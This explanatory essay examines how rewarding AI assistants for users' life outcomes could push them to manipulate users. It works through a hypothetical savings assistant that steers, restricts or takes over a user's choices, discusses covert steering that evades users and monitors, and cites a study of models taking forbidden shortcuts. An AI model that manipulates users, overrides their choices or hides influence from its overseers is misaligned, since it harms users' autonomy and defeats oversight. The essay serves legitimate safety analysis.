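# Why an AI assistant rewarded for users' life outcomes may steer or override their choices

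## What it means to reward an assistant for users' life outcomes

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language and that plans and carries out actions on their behalf, in line with their expectations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. People ask these systems for help with debts, diets and marriages as well as spreadsheets. Developers have mostly trained them on approval, which means that people judge answers and training makes the kinds they favour more common. Some researchers now propose to train them on what later happens to the user, such as whether savings grew or whether the user came to regret a decision. An *outcome-rewarded assistant* is any assistant trained to raise a measured result in users' lives, rather than their approval of its answers.

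Rewarding an assistant for users' life outcomes is appealing because users may welcome bad advice. But those outcomes depend on what users choose, so an assistant can raise its reward by changing their choices as well as by giving better help. Training on outcomes could therefore favour assistants that manipulate users, narrow their options, decide for them, or influence which results are recorded.

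### Reward, policy and horizon

In reinforcement learning a program improves by trial and score. It does something, a number comes back (the *reward*), and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that whatever preceded a high number becomes more likely next time. The program's *policy* is its rule of behaviour: for every situation, how likely it is to take each available action. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

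$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen when the program follows $\pi$, including whatever the user might do in response. $H$ is the *horizon*, meaning how far ahead the rewards that count in training reach. If $H$ covers a single reply, only the score for that reply matters. If it covers six months, the reply also gets credit or blame for what happens in those months. (Many systems have no sharp cut-off and give later rewards less and less weight, which has a similar effect.)

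The algorithm uses only the reward number. Suppose one reply persuades a user to save by explaining compound interest, another persuades them with a half-truth, and both lead to the same savings balance. Training strengthens both replies equally unless the developer has designed the reward to distinguish between them. So saying that an assistant "has a reason" to do something can mean simply that doing it raises $J$, without implying that the assistant wants anything.

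### Approval now or a result later

The usual way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare candidate responses and indicate which they prefer, and training then makes responses like those more likely (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). Denton, Davani and colleagues, a mostly Google-based group, object in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that raters judge individual responses in real time, which leaves out delayed and cumulative effects. They think training a model on written principles instead of ratings doesn't fix this, because it still generally deals with isolated outputs.

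Anderson and colleagues give the case of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a comforting reply, and it may even be true. Over several weeks, such replies can delay an honest look at the situation, but rating each turn separately will never penalize that delay. There is some evidence from real use that users' immediate approval can differ from their later judgment. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for conversations that might undermine users' agency. Users tended to rate these exchanges favourably in the moment but poorly once they appeared to have acted on them. This pattern in ratings doesn't by itself show that rewarding later results would have produced better advice.

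An outcome reward replaces the rating with a later measurement, such as an account balance after six months, a diabetic user's blood sugar, or whether a job-seeker has found work. It could also be the user's answer when asked three weeks later whether they regret the decision. That answer is still an opinion, but the user gives it after living with the choice for a while.

The delay makes it hard to tell which replies affected the outcome, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Over six months, a user might get a pay rise, pay to fix a broken boiler and have perhaps forty conversations with the assistant, and their balance at the end doesn't show which reply helped. Anderson and colleagues think this problem explains why training shifts towards signals that are frequent and readily available, such as engagement.

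An outcome reward often depends on a decision the user makes after reading the assistant's reply, so anything that shifts the decision shifts the reward. An approval reward can be given before the user has done anything except read. Approval rewards have a smaller version of this problem because flattery wins ratings. This is called *sycophancy*, which means agreement or endorsement that the evidence doesn't justify. But flattery only has to influence what users think of an answer, while changing their bank balances requires an assistant to influence what they do with their money.

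Training has access only to a record of the result. This number, the *recorded outcome*, may differ from what happened to the user. For example, a balance at one bank leaves out savings at another.

### The proposal for a well-being mode

Ashton Anderson, Harsh Kumar, Louis Tay and Karina Vold made the fullest recent case for training on later results in an August 2026 paper. They ask every provider of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to give users a mode that they can choose to switch on, that most people can get access to, and that the provider trains and tests for its effect on well-being over the long term. They don't ask providers to change the default assistant, and they consider immediate preference a reasonable target for tasks such as coding and summaries. They are concerned with emotional support and everyday guidance, where a reply can affect beliefs and decisions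 long after the conversation ends.

In this mode the user would choose among three roles. A *concierge* does what the user asks, a *collaborator* thinks the matter through with them, and a *coach* challenges them when it matters. The choice is supposed to change how the assistant behaves throughout a conversation, not just its tone. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence. The user can overrule it or switch modes, and this freedom is the core of the authors' answer to the charge of paternalism.

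Anderson and colleagues define long-horizon outcomes as effects that can appear days, weeks or longer after the interaction. Their examples are reduced regret, sustained progress toward goals, better self-regulation, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. To measure them, they suggest opt-in follow-ups. Providers would first use these for evaluation, and only later for training if validation supports it. For studies, they suggest measures specific to the decision at hand along with existing questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a short survey of several aspects of flourishing.

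They then describe three kinds of training signal, at very different costs.

The easiest signal to collect scores each reply for behaviours that psychology links to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate ambiguity instead of settling it too early, inviting the user to take another person's perspective, and keeping emotional support separate from endorsement. Someone still has to check that these behaviours correlate with outcomes that matter. This signal rewards conduct that researchers expect to lead to good outcomes. Because the assistant's reward doesn't depend on what the user later does, much of the worry about outcome rewards doesn't apply.

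A more expensive signal comes from a *value model*, a second model that learns to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. Its predictions can fill the long gap before the real outcome arrives. Anderson and colleagues mention a technique called potential-based shaping, which in its simplest form adds to the reward at each turn the change in the prediction:

$$F_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

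Here $V(s_t)$ is the predicted outcome at turn $t$. If the developer fixes $V$ at zero once the episode has ended, these additions sum to $-V(s_0)$, the negative of the first prediction, no matter what the assistant wrote in between. Shaping therefore doesn't change which policy is best, though it speeds up learning. The paper stresses that shaping helps with credit assignment but does nothing to specify the right objective. So if influencing the user was the best-scoring policy under the final outcome, it still is after shaping.

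The most labor-intensive signal compares whole trajectories, ranking conversations that end in lower regret or greater clarity above those that end with "I wish I'd seen it sooner." This avoids having to divide credit finely within a trajectory, but someone has to collect outcome labels over time.

Anderson and colleagues want to use signals from users' lives in a training process with several separate targets, including truthfulness and agency, and with explicit bounds on failures such as manipulation. How well those bounds would hold is a separate question, but a critic who objects to maximizing a single outcome measure is criticizing a simpler proposal than theirs.

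### What companies train on now

The well-being mode is only a proposal. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes the project behind it. The three-year project has US$3.6 million from the Templeton Foundation and aims to develop methods for designing psychologically beneficial AI agents and for evaluating their effects on people.

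Anderson and colleagues write that existing alignment agendas do not make long-term well-being a target of post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behavior. Denton and colleagues write that evidence about long-term effects "rarely informs" training objectives. Neither paper names a deployed assistant that learns from users' life outcomes. They could have missed one, since companies publish only part of what goes into their training and both papers concentrate on conversational systems built on large language models. An outcome reward would be far easier to build for a budgeting or diabetes app that already holds the user's balance or glucose readings, but neither paper surveys such apps.

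Companies measure how users fare. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September for *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), as reported in News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). Time spent with Claude showed almost no relationship with reported well-being, and Anthropic says an observational study can't establish whether AI use affects well-being, well-being affects AI use, or something else affects both. Scores like these would be a poor reward for individual replies. The MIT Media Lab, with OpenAI, ran a four-week randomized trial of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, measuring self-reported loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

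Findings of this kind can affect a model indirectly. Anthropic says that its research on societal impacts feeds into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. In this process, people read a finding and decide what to change. The worry about outcome rewards concerns a different process, in which an algorithm searches for whatever replies raise the survey scores.

Other efforts score the assistant's conduct. Anthropic uses sycophancy as one metric for Claude, partly because excessive agreement may harm users' long-term well-being. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI drew on mental-health professionals for a benchmark that checks whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages users to seek human help. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok,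 Kirkland and colleagues, applies 809 behavioural metrics to ten models, but the conversations are simulated, so they don't affect any real user's life.

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social platforms, are probably the closest widely used systems to an assistant rewarded for users' life outcomes. Denton and colleagues recount that platforms first optimized for clicks, views and likes, and later for "long-term value", which they mostly measured as retention or sustained engagement. So systems with a longer horizon already exist, but whether users keep coming back may have little to do with whether they are better off.

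### Dana and the savings assistant

A hypothetical example illustrates the difficulty. Dana has some spare money at the end of the month and will either save it or spend it. Her savings assistant is rewarded based on an accurate record of her savings. It gets a reward of 10 if she saves and 4 if she spends.

Dana's *own value* is how good a result is by her own informed and considered ranking, including things that no measure records. Saving is worth 10 to her. Spending is worth 12, because in this first version she spends only for a good reason, such as a flight to visit a sick parent.

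The assistant can behave in four ways. It can give her balanced information about both options. It can *steer* her, leaving the choice to her but changing what she chooses to raise the reward, perhaps by dwelling on the price of the flight. It can *restrict* her options, for instance by moving the money to an account with slow withdrawals. Or it can *take over* and make the transfer itself.

| What the assistant does | Chance that Dana saves | Expected reward | Expected own value |
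|---|---|---|---|
| Informs her evenly | 0.50 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Steers her | 0.80 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| Restricts her options | 0.95 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| Takes over | 0.99 | 9.94 | 10.02 |

For steering, the expected reward is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8$ and the expected own value is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 12 = 10.4$. In general, if $p$ is the chance that Dana saves:

$$\text{reward} = 4 + 6p \qquad \text{own value} = 12 - 2p$$

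Every increase in $p$ raises the first figure and lowers the second, because the record ranks saving above spending and Dana prefers spending. Training doesn't use her 12, so nothing in training counteracts the rise in $p$. Most of the gain in reward comes from steering, which adds 1.8 to the score for even information. Going from restriction to a complete takeover adds only 0.24.

The result depends on the assumption that Dana's spending is worth more to her than saving. If it is worth 9 instead of 12, her expected own value becomes $9 + p$, which rises with the reward, and the assistant that takes over scores best in both columns. Somebody who thinks that people mostly spend badly will find this second case more realistic and could start a defence of outcome rewards from it. Better measurement would also help. Asking Dana some weeks later whether she has regrets might well capture the value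 of the flight, which a savings balance misses.

The table keeps the values of 10 and 12 fixed however the result comes about. If Dana minds being steered or finding her money locked away, the lower rows overstate how much she values the result. The table also shows only which behaviour scores higher, and a trained assistant won't necessarily learn that behaviour. Training can only strengthen behaviour that the assistant tries at some point, and an assistant without access to Dana's accounts can't move her money.

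## Why an outcome reward gives reasons to influence choices

Dana's assistant scores higher by steering her than by informing her evenly, but only because the example's numbers make it so. For the same to hold of real assistants, five things have to be true:

1. The assistant's reward depends on a recorded outcome in the user's life.
2. That outcome depends on what the user chooses.
3. The assistant can affect what the user chooses.
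4. Training finds behaviour that raises the reward and reinforces it.
5. Nothing in the reward counts against influencing the user.

The first three together mean that an assistant can gain reward by changing the user's choices. If the fourth is also true, training pushes the assistant towards doing so. The fifth means that nothing in the reward discourages this, because the reward doesn't depend on how the assistant got the result.

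Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* gives an early and more general version of this argument, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. If such a system has a goal, and some of the steps towards it involve users, then by default it has an incentive to "optimize" the users as well. For example, a system that carries out instructions will predict more success when people give it easier instructions. Expected total reward, $J(\pi)$, averages over the user's responses, so a policy can score higher by changing those responses unless the designer prevents it. Sustained progress toward goals, one of the outcomes that Anderson and colleagues want to reward, has this problem in a simple form, since progress comes faster when the user settles for an easier goal.

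### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check whether an agent could gain by influencing something, using a drawing called a *causal influence diagram*. Each arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. A decision node stands for what the agent does, and a utility node stands for the quantity that training maximizes. Everything else that matters is a structure node.

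Dana's diagram starts with the assistant's decision, $D$. An arrow runs from $D$ to her beliefs, because a message about the price of the flight affects what she thinks about buying it. If the assistant can move her money, another arrow runs from $D$ to her options. Her beliefs and options both affect her choice, her choice affects the savings record, and the record determines the reward, $U$:

$$D \to \text{beliefs} \to \text{choice} \to \text{record} \to U$$

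$$D \to \text{options} \to \text{choice} \to \text{record} \to U$$

If the assistant can make the transfer itself, the diagram also has an arrow from $D$ directly to the record, because the assistant can then change the balance without any choice by Dana.

Now take any variable $X$ in the diagram. Suppose the agent could set its effect on $X$ separately from all its other effects. If that would make a difference to the reward, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$. In symbols, some alternative decision $d$ has to satisfy the following for every optimal policy $\pi^*$:

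$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes when it decides, and $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have if the agent did $d$. The term $U_{X_d}$ is what the reward would be if $X$ had that value but the agent's actual decision and its effects by other routes stayed the same.

Suppose Dana's assistant can only talk, and either informs her evenly or steers her. Steering is optimal and gives an average reward of 8.8. To test for an incentive on her choice, we keep the steering message but replace her choice with the one she would have made after even-handed information. Her chance of saving drops from 0.8 to 0.5, and the expected reward drops to 7.0. Because the two sides of the formula differ, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her choice.

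The diagram alone, without any numbers, can show that such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits one on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. The decision must be able to affect $X$, and $X$ must be able to affect the utility. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that an earlier definition covered anything an agent would benefit from setting. By that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

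| Variable | Can the assistant affect it? | Does it affect the reward? | Is a control incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her options | Only with access to her money | Yes | Only with access to her money |
| Her choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The savings record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her parent's illness | No | Yes, through her choice | No |
| Her own value | Yes | No | No |

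In the last row, the assistant gains nothing from making things worse for Dana by her own standards. When steering lowers her expected own value from 11.0 to 10.4, that loss is a side effect, which the definition excludes.

The diagram also changes with the training signal. Scoring only the assistant's conduct, the cheapest of Anderson and colleagues' three signals, removes the path from Dana's choice to the reward. If a developer instead rewards a value model's prediction, the path runs through the model's inputs, including Dana's messages. The assistant could then earn more reward by getting her to write like someone who is about to save. Some researchers propose removing such paths.

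Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender rewarded for clicks, whose posts affect users' opinions and therefore what users click on. They suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the recommender could get more clicks by choosing posts that provoke strong feelings. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) applies the same kind of diagram to media recommendation and adds a simulation in which a standard learning algorithm learned to shift simulated users' preferences.

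### What a path in the diagram doesn't establish

A path in the diagram shows only that some set of numbers would create an incentive. If the assistant earned 7 whether Dana saved or spent, one could draw the same arrows, but the assistant would gain nothing by influencing her choice. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of incentives, and that one must know the causal relationships before drawing them. Their theorems cover only a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a policy for a long conversation.

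The assistant can have an incentive to influence Dana's choice even when giving her balanced information earns more reward than steering her. Suppose she resents pressure, so that dwelling on the price of the flight cuts her chance of saving to 0.3. The expected reward is then 5.8 for steering her and 7.0 for informing her. The assistant still has an instrumental control incentive on her choice, because its expected reward would fall by 1.2 if it informed her but her choice responded as if it had steered her.

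Good advice works through the same arrows in the diagrams as bad advice. An assistant that explains compound interest to Dana changes her beliefs, and through them her choice. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of a system that decides the order of maths exercises. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. An incentive to influence users therefore doesn't seem to be a defect in itself. The diagrams show that the assistant has a reason to influence users, but this leads to manipulation only if manipulative influence earns more reward than honest influence in some cases and nothing else in the reward offsets the difference.

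### How much influence is there to gain from?

An outcome reward gives an assistant a reason to influence users' choices even though much of what happens to users is outside their control. Whether a job-seeker finds work depends on employers, and Dana's balance depends partly on her boiler.

It makes the incentive harder to learn from, but doesn't make it smaller. Suppose a developer tries a steering version and an informing version of the assistant on fifty users each, all like Dana. The average rewards should differ by 1.8, a little over three standard errors, which is enough to stand out from chance. Now let unrelated events move each user's reward up or down with a standard deviation of 30 points, about ten times the spread that saving or spending causes. The expected gap is still 1.8, but the developer needs roughly 6,000 users per version to see it as clearly. A small pilot would miss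 it and a company with a million users wouldn't. (Finding out which of forty replies did the steering is a harder problem than comparing two whole versions.)

The size of the incentive depends on how easily an assistant can change what people do. Carroll and colleagues expect little incentive where a system's outputs barely affect people, and often some incentive where influence is easy. For small purchases, influence looks easy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 frequent e-book readers each choose a book to receive. Of those who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A chatbot that merely showed sponsored books first got 26.8%, which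 wasn't significantly different from search, so persuasion seems to explain most of the increase. Werner, Soraperra, Calvano and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had already found that conversational models could significantly shift consumers' preferences.

A free e-book matters much less than a decision about debt or a sick parent, but people also act on chatbots' advice about serious matters, or report that they do. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites work in which people said they had followed AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment on moral advice in which few participants adopted advice that the AI had justified badly. That is somewhat reassuring, but an assistant that learns from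 outcomes could respond by finding better justifications or ones that merely sound better.

### Users who notice and leave

A user who catches an assistant steering them may stop using it. Anderson and colleagues mention a milder effect, in which heavy-handed guidance provokes resistance and lowers engagement. If the assistant gets no reward from users who leave, an outcome reward penalizes getting caught steering, even without a rule against it.

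We can use Dana's numbers to calculate how large that penalty would have to be. If a share $q$ of users notice and leave, and each departure counts as zero, the average reward for steering is $(1-q) \times 8.8$. This falls below the 7.0 for even information once $q$ exceeds about 0.20. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, 22.3% of the participants who talked to the persuading chatbot reported noticing any bias. If Dana's assistant lost that share of its users, the average reward for steering would be about 6.8, slightly less than for even information.

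But when Salvi and colleagues told the model to hide its intent, only 14.6% of participants reported any bias. The model became less persuasive, with sponsored choices falling from 61.2% to 40.7%, but that was still well above the rate with search. For Dana's assistant, a hidden method that lost 14.6% of users would beat even information if it raised her chance of saving to about 0.70. These rates come from book shopping and are only an illustration, but they suggest that if users leave when they notice steering, an assistant has more reason to steer in ways that are harder to notice.

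The penalty also applies only if the assistant's developer counts departures as failures. If people who leave drop out of the data, the assistant isn't penalized for driving them away. And some users can't easily leave. Dana's bank may have built the assistant into the only app that shows her balance, or she may have spent a year teaching it about her finances.

### From an incentive to a behaviour

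A trained assistant may not steer users even where steering would clearly raise its reward. According to Carroll and colleagues, a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data, training or capacity, or because training settled on a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would score higher.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three stages of an incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a particular learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

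Krueger and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple problem. A program has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so guessing zero for both gives the lowest expected error in the current round. But guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn to do this. The researchers then added an outer loop that trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with altered copies of the best. Although the loop used the same measure of error, the programs often began guessing above 0.5. The outer loop compares performance over many rounds, so it can favour a guess that reduces error only in later rounds.

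The same thing could happen to an assistant whose developer never trains it on life outcomes. Suppose a company trains every reply on raters' immediate judgments, but keeps releasing whichever version leaves its users with the most savings. Choosing releases this way creates an outer loop with a horizon of months. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility for recommender systems, where rounds of retraining and tuning might push towards long-term manipulation that raises profits. The loop would be slow, since each release gives the company only one comparison. Even so, a short horizon in the training code doesn't guarantee that the incentive stays hidden.

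Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has a more basic objection to predicting a system's behaviour from its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens whatever the system was computing when it did well, rather than giving it a goal. If somebody presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can, the robot gets better at spotting and picking up trash. It may learn that the button exists and still have no reason to press it. Turner rejects the common reply that training selects for high reward and so must produce something that pursues reward. He answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that optimize for it, and that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that reliably comes with it.

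Turner also rejects the appeal to theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, because they depend on conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as trying every action. A system that never tries a high-scoring behaviour gets no reinforcement for it, just as a person who avoids a rewarding drug gets none for taking it. Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a separate model of the world, and says he hasn't analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model.

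Turner's main claim is compatible with the argument about Dana, which requires reinforcement but not an assistant that cares about its score. He defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Steering Dana doesn't fit that definition, because she does save the money. An assistant in which training has strengthened something like "get the user to save" could steer her without representing a reward. Turner does undermine the inference from "steering scores highest" to "the trained assistant will steer", because training can reinforce steering only if the assistant tries it.

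Training can reinforce steering only if the model sometimes does it, and a chatbot easily could. Carroll and colleagues note that language models seem to learn both persuasive and manipulative behaviour from internet text. Among thousands of attempts, some replies will happen to dwell a little too long on the price of a flight. The model is much less likely to produce by accident a plan to lock Dana's money away, because that takes several steps with banking tools. This is a reason to expect steering to appear before restriction or takeover, even though those score higher in Dana's table.

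Earlier training can also leave habits that persist despite an incentive to break them. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models office-style computer tasks with a tempting shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. When the shortcut was the only way to finish, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. These results show that most of the models already had fairly good habits. The study didn't train the models on the tasks, so it can't show how long such habits would last if breaking them kept earning reward.

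Telling a model about an incentive is a poor substitute for training on one. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that stating an incentive in a prompt isn't enough to make a model act on it, whereas incentives built into the structure of bargaining and committee tasks did affect behaviour. So if a chatbot is told "you are graded on Dana's savings" and still gives balanced advice, that is weak evidence about how a chatbot would behave after months of training that rewarded her savings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers more direct evidence about the effect of training, reporting that training models on whether they convinced the user can make them more persuasive.

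### Rewards that count against influence

Anderson and colleagues would reject the last of the five claims, because they want training to put explicit bounds on manipulation. In Dana's case, a penalty of more than 1.8 for steering would make even-handed information the best policy if the developer could always recognise steering. If a monitor caught it only 30% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 6. Training would also favour any form of steering that the monitor tended to miss. So a weaker version of the claim still holds, namely that the reward contains nothing that *reliably* counts against influence.

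A better outcome measure might make a monitor unnecessary. If Dana minds having been steered, she may say so when someone asks about regrets, and her answer would lower the reward. Salvi and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how strong that correction might be. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after learning which books the chatbot had been promoting. The share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points.

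The persuasion may have done little harm, since most people who wanted the book still wanted it once they knew about the steering. Or people may tend to stand by choices they have already made, however they came to make them. Either way, a regret survey would have detected only a little of the steering, even though the participants in this experiment had been told about it. Dana would have to work it out herself before she could hold it against the assistant.

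## Advice, persuasion and manipulation

A developer who wants to penalise steering has to decide which kinds of influence to penalise. Dana's assistant has many ways of getting her to save instead of buying the flight, and few people would object to all of them. It could explain what the money would earn over ten years, for instance. This is *rational persuasion*, which means changing someone's mind by giving them reasons that they can weigh for themselves. Four other approaches are harder to judge:

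- **A true but one-sided warning.** The assistant tells Dana that the fare has risen by a third since spring and that her last trip left her overdrawn. Both statements are true, but it doesn't mention that she can afford this trip.
- **A default setting.** The app ticks a box that moves her spare money into savings each month. She can untick it.
- **Flattery.** The assistant tells her that she is wonderfully disciplined and surely won't slip now.
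- **An invented deadline.** It tells her that a good interest rate ends tonight, when the rate has no end date.

The invented deadline is *deception*, which Carroll and colleagues describe as intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. True statements can also deceive. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane can mislead you by telling you about real recent crashes. Likewise, the warning about the fare is deceptive if it is meant to make Dana think she can't afford the trip.

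The default setting is a *nudge*, a deliberate and subtle influence on how people decide that leaves all their options open. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term for influences that lead people to better choices. Defenders of nudges often point out that some default is unavoidable, since the box has to start either ticked or unticked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) answers that passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

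*Coercion* means leaving somebody with only one acceptable choice. If the assistant threatened to stop paying Dana's rent unless she saved, she would fully understand her situation and have good reason to give in. Coercion works by changing a person's options, so it is closer to restriction than to steering.

*Manipulation* is steering that is covert or bypasses the user's reasoning. Carroll and colleagues count deception as a special case of it. Whether the flattery, the default and the one-sided warning also count as manipulation depends on the definition.

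### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't choose a single definition. They describe four features that definitions of manipulation use in different combinations.

The first is *incentive*. Incentive alone can't distinguish manipulation from honest advice, because an outcome reward gives an assistant reasons for both. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, as when a chatbot imitates a manipulative character from a novel in its training data.

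A system has *intent*, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this isn't a claim about machine minds. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal version counts an action as intended if the agent performed it, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own model of the world and its own utility function. Dana's assistant would meet this condition if its model predicted a reward of 8.8 for steering her and 7.0 for informing her evenly. But a language model's model of the world is implicit, so researchers can't read those figures off directly. Dropping the intent requirement causes a different problem, because a single manipulative reply that a system tried at random during training would then count as manipulation.

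According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Klenk describes manipulators as careless. A manipulator influences someone without regard to whether the method reveals reasons for that person to do what the manipulator wants. Training on a savings balance fits this description, because it rewards the assistant regardless of how it got Dana to save. On Klenk's account, a system can also manipulate people without planning to mislead them.

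*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, people who know about the influence and meaningfully assent to it are being persuaded, and people who know but don't assent are being coerced. But if Dana notices flattery, dislikes it and could easily ignore it, she doesn't seem to be coerced, because she still has more than one acceptable choice. It is also unclear what has to be hidden. Dana knows that her app promotes saving, but she may not know that training rewarded the app for her balance, or why it mentioned the overdraft. Researchers could ask users whether they noticed any influence, but users can be wrong about how a system works, and the question may prompt them to say yes.

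The last feature is *harm*. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. By this standard, steering harms Dana if spending is worth 12 to her but benefits her if it is worth only 9. Many people would still object to a half-truth that did her good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few if any defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. (Whether an assistant may override people for their own good is a separate question about paternalism.)

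### Hidden influence or induced mistakes

Philosophers disagree about which of these features matter most. An influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Robert Noggle looks instead at the state of mind that the influence produces. In 1996 he wrote that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulation is the attempt to make somebody's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice.

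Applied to Dana's assistant, the two accounts agree only about the invented deadline.

| Approach | Is it hidden influence? | Does it induce a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided warning | Yes, if Dana takes it for balanced advice | Yes, if she gives the price too much weight |
| Default setting | No, if she can see the box and why it is ticked | Only if she leaves it ticked against her own better judgment |
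| Obvious flattery | No | Yes, if it makes her feel a pride that the situation doesn't warrant |
| Invented deadline | Yes | Yes |

The main difficulty for the hidden-influence account is that people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulation, although the target can hardly fail to notice them. Some defenders reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. But when a teenager nags for a new phone, everyone knows what the teenager wants.

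Nagging is also a problem for Noggle's 1996 account, because it doesn't obviously produce a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In a 2025 book he extends the account to pressure, arguing that it works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which he also counts as a mistake. Dana might save just to stop the reminders, even though she is sure that she should visit her parent instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this explanation will convince people.

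Accounts of manipulation also differ on whose standards determine what counts as a mistake. In 1996 Noggle used the influencer's own standards, so a manipulator is someone who tries to make others fall short of ideals that the manipulator accepts. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant attempt to clarify the concept. Noggle's account is awkward to apply to an assistant that may have no stable view of how Dana ought to feel about a flight. Other philosophers avoid this problem by using an objective standard, but a developer who adopts one has to know what Dana has good reason to do, and can't learn that from a savings balance.

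A developer may not need to settle the dispute. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the specific feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether that feature is a problem. For an AI assistant, false statements are an obvious feature to start with.

### Steering without telling a lie

A ban on false statements would stop an assistant from inventing a deadline, but not from steering users. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that an adviser can change what a fully rational person does by choosing what information to produce, even if the adviser reports it honestly.

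Their main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of all defendants, half of whom are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, yet she convicts twice as many people as she would after a perfect one.

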